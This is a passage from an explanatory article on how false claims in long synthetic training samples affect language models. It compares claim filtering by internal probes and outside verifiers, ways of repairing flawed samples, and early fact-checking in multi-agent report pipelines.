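The 7.4-point drop is measured from 86.9 percent, the highest accuracy any training run reached. The model with standard training lost only 2.6 points from its own starting accuracy. Stopping early might reduce the loss, since the researchers measured preferences after the fourth epoch but factual accuracy at the end of training.

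*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier studies with similar findings, including one in which training on widely known facts produced more accurate models than training on obscure ones. This is another reason to check long samples, because even when the obscure details a teacher adds to fill space are true, a smaller model is less likely to know them.

### Filtering claims by what the model knows

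*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether it is better to keep the claims that an outside source supports or those that the model itself treats as true. The biography experiment had six steps:

1. Choose a source of text for each of about 7,200 people. One version used the opening of the person's Wikipedia article, and the other used ten biographies written by the model that was to be trained.
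2. Split the text into claims.
3. Filter the claims. The outside filter kept a claim if a small verifier found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true.
4. Keep the same number of claims from each version of a sample, so that differences in length would not affect the comparison.
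5. Have another model combine the remaining claims into a text. If none remained, use a refusal such as "I don't know much about" the person.
6. Fine-tune the model and check its biographies of 932 other people against Wikipedia.

The probe learned from claims about a separate set of 250 people, which the outside verifier had labeled. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Training text | Filter | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Refusals |
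|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 29.6% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | None | 54.9% | 10 | 27% |
| Wikipedia | Internal | 66.9% | 11 | 32% |
| Model-written | Random | 53.4% | 13 | 29% |
| Model-written | Outside | 69.5% | 11 | 28% |
| Model-written | Internal | 76.6% | 11 | 29% |

Text from Wikipedia was the most accurate training data but gave one of the worst results. This is probably because it contained more facts the model hadn't learned, which trained the model to write about things beyond what it had learned. Applying the internal filter to the same text raised precision by 12 points. A team with access to the internal activity of the model it is training could use a probe in the same way to filter samples from a stronger teacher model.

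The internal filter also beat the outside one on the model's own text, even though it let through more claims that Wikipedia did not support. The claims that only the internal filter accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed. The internal filter's advantage ranged from 0.1 to 8 points across the three models and three subjects tested.

About half of the total improvement came from the model learning to write short biographies and refuse more often, rather than from choosing accurate claims. Keeping claims at random raised precision from 29.6 to 53.4 percent. Before training, a biography contained about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. After training with the internal filter, it contained about eight supported and two or three unsupported, and the model refused to write 29 percent of the biographies.

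The difference between random and outside filtering roughly indicates how much harm false claims inside long samples do. If the original biographies were about as accurate as the untrained model's test answers, about 70 percent of randomly chosen claims were unsupported. Replacing them with supported claims improved precision by 16 points. If the effect is proportional, each percentage point of claim error in the training data lowers the trained model's precision by about a quarter of a point, and the invented dataset's error rate of 0.43 percent would lower it by about 0.1 points. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the effect may not be proportional and these errors came from the model itself. Errors from a stronger teacher could be less familiar to the model and do more harm.

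All three models had about 7 billion parameters and already contained some information about many of the subjects. An internal filter is a poor choice for a team that wants to teach new facts, because it removes those facts. It also keeps any falsehood that the model already contains. For medical or legal data, a team should require outside support first and use the probe only to decide which supported claims to leave out.

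### What each remedy costs

A team that finds a false claim in a long sample has four main options:

| Option | Coverage | Coherence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the sample | Loses all its true claims and perhaps the subject | Unaffected in other samples | Shifts the dataset toward short samples |
| Delete the false claims | Loses some detail | Can leave gaps and broken references | Slightly shorter |
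| Rewrite from sources | Keeps the subject and can add facts | Usually good, but needs another check | Often longer |
| Keep the sample | Loses nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Discarding flawed samples removes many true claims when errors are rare. In the invented dataset, the 150 flawed samples among the longest 500 contain about 225 false claims and 14,775 true ones, so discarding them loses about 66 true claims for each false one. But if a sample has many false claims or its main conclusion is wrong, little of it is worth saving.

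A poor verifier also does less damage when only the flagged claims are deleted, rather than whole samples. The verifier in the earlier example, which caught 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flagged 5 percent of true ones, would flag nearly every long sample, so discarding flagged samples would leave very few. Deleting only the flagged claims would remove about 180 false and 2,500 true claims from the 500 samples, reducing the claim error rate from 0.45 to 0.10 percent. Each sample would lose about five true claims, and someone would have to repair the text around the gaps.

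Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, taught a model to follow instructions about accuracy by deleting claims from its training samples. They had Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people and estimate how likely each claim was to be true. They then removed claims, starting with the least certain, until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a target. GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a text, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. The model trained on about 3,300 such examples, each with its target stated in the prompt.

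After training, 23.6 percent of the model's biographies were fully supported when it was prompted for complete certainty, compared with none from the untrained model given the same instruction. When the trained model was prompted for 90 percent certainty, only 12.6 percent of biographies reached that level. A fully supported biography also meets the 90 percent target, so the strict instruction worked better for both goals. Stricter targets produce less informative biographies because the method meets them by leaving claims out.

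Deleting or correcting one claim can make the next sentence unclear or false. Suppose the Eiffel Tower sample followed its false statement about the Empire State Building with "That building then held the record for about 40 years." If an editor deletes the false statement, "that building" has nothing to refer to. If the editor replaces the name with the Chrysler Building, the next sentence becomes false, because that building held the record for less than a year.

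Having a model rewrite the rest of the sample avoids some of these problems but doesn't make the new text accurate. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested answers in which an early factual error was followed by others. Correcting the first error reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. Replacing it with a different false claim helped about as much, so the improvement may have come mainly from regenerating the rest of the answer. Nearly half of the corrected answers still contained a later error, so a team should check everything the model writes after a correction.

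Rewriting from a source depends heavily on the editor. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, had Llama-3-8B answer 534 questions about a television, using passages from its manual. A person or a language model then corrected the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each version:

| Training answers | Factual precision on 50 test questions |
|---|---|
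| No fine-tuning | 90.8% |
| Uncorrected | 88.0% |
| Corrected by a person | 88.1% |
| Corrected by Llama-3-70B | 82.0% |
| Corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% |

The weaker editor's corrections made the training data worse than no correction, and no correction method restored the model's original precision. The differences between the better versions are too small to interpret with 50 questions. The model trained on GPT-4o's corrections also gave longer answers than the one trained on a person's corrections, averaging 28 words or tokens compared with 24, without a clear gain in accuracy. A team that rewrites samples to remove errors should therefore ask the editor not to add anything.

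Lewis and colleagues got better results when a language model used the manual to write both new questions and their answers, and GPT-4o corrected them. Training Llama-3-8B on corrected versions of its own answers worked about as well as training it on answers from GPT-4o, with precision of 92.1 and 91.2 percent respectively. Adding 100 examples in which the right response was to admit ignorance raised precision from 92.1 to 94.6 percent. Human raters found hallucinations in six of 100 answers from this model, compared with 13 from the model before fine-tuning. For questions that can't be answered from the source, writing "I don't know" as the answer may be more useful than discarding the sample.

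Keeping flawed samples is easiest to justify when they teach a method instead of facts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), corrupting 70 percent of the digits in worked solutions lowered the trained model's average score by only 4.3 points, to 62 percent. Corrupting all the digits lowered it to 2.7 percent. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can train a model better than correct solutions written by people. Many steps in the model-written solutions are valid, and their style is closer to that of the model being trained.

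The benefit of flawed solutions depends on the task. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), training on only correct solutions improved accuracy by 4.78 percent on a mathematics competition, but including incorrect ones improved it by 1.66 percent on the competition's harder problems. A model can learn how to organize a calculation from an example with wrong numbers. These findings don't carry over to a sample about visa rules, because a model can't learn the right waiting period from an example that gives the wrong one.

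A worked solution can also contain material that is safe to trim. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) removed the text that followed the conclusion in long solutions with correct answers, and this improved the models trained on them. Trimming this way keeps the conclusion, which cutting every sample at a fixed length can remove. The method should work less well for an encyclopedia-style article, where the last paragraph may be as informative as the first.

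For most factual data, deleting a false claim is a sensible first choice if the claim is a detail that nothing else depends on. If later statements build on it, rewriting from a source is safer. If the subject is common elsewhere in the dataset, discarding the sample loses little information. If the false claim would do little harm, the team can keep the sample as it is.

### Checking facts before the long text exists

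A team can avoid many repairs by checking the facts before the teacher model turns them into a long text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings.

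In one example, the first agent's notes gave Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. The second agent used the wrong figure to calculate an incorrect increase of 8.3 percent. The third wrongly attributed the increase to supply problems, and the fourth approved the report.

The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage and tested how easily two kinds of checker could find them at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference data:

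| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came before the narrative was finished, and the final review made little difference.

In another experiment, 60.7 percent of the planted errors remained in the final report without checks. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4 percent, and checks after each of the first three stages reduced it to 16.2 percent. The check of the extracted figures alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, almost as many as all three together.

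Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also sent corrections to the next agent. A late check followed by a rewrite would have done better than 58.4 percent. The decline in detection from one stage to the next is more convincing evidence for checking early. Both experiments used numbers with known correct values, which are much easier to check than most claims in a biography or an advice column.

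The early checks lowered the average quality score of the reports to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the only check came at the end. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong number but didn't use the correction, leaving a gap in the report.

To apply this to synthetic data, a team could have the teacher first list the facts it will use, with a source for each. A verifier checks the list, someone corrects or removes the facts that fail, and the teacher writes the sample from the resulting list. False alarms do less damage at this stage than after the sample is written. If the verifier wrongly rejects three of 60 true facts, the sample covers slightly less but has no gaps, because the teacher never wrote about those three.

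The team can also check the list for facts that are new to the model it is training. It can turn each fact into a question, ask the model several times, and leave out facts the model never gets right, unless the data is meant to teach new facts.

The finished text still needs a check, because the teacher can add claims, connect true facts with a false explanation or omit an important condition. The check can focus on statements that are not on the list. The team should also base the sample's length on the number of approved facts, so that the teacher doesn't have to invent more.
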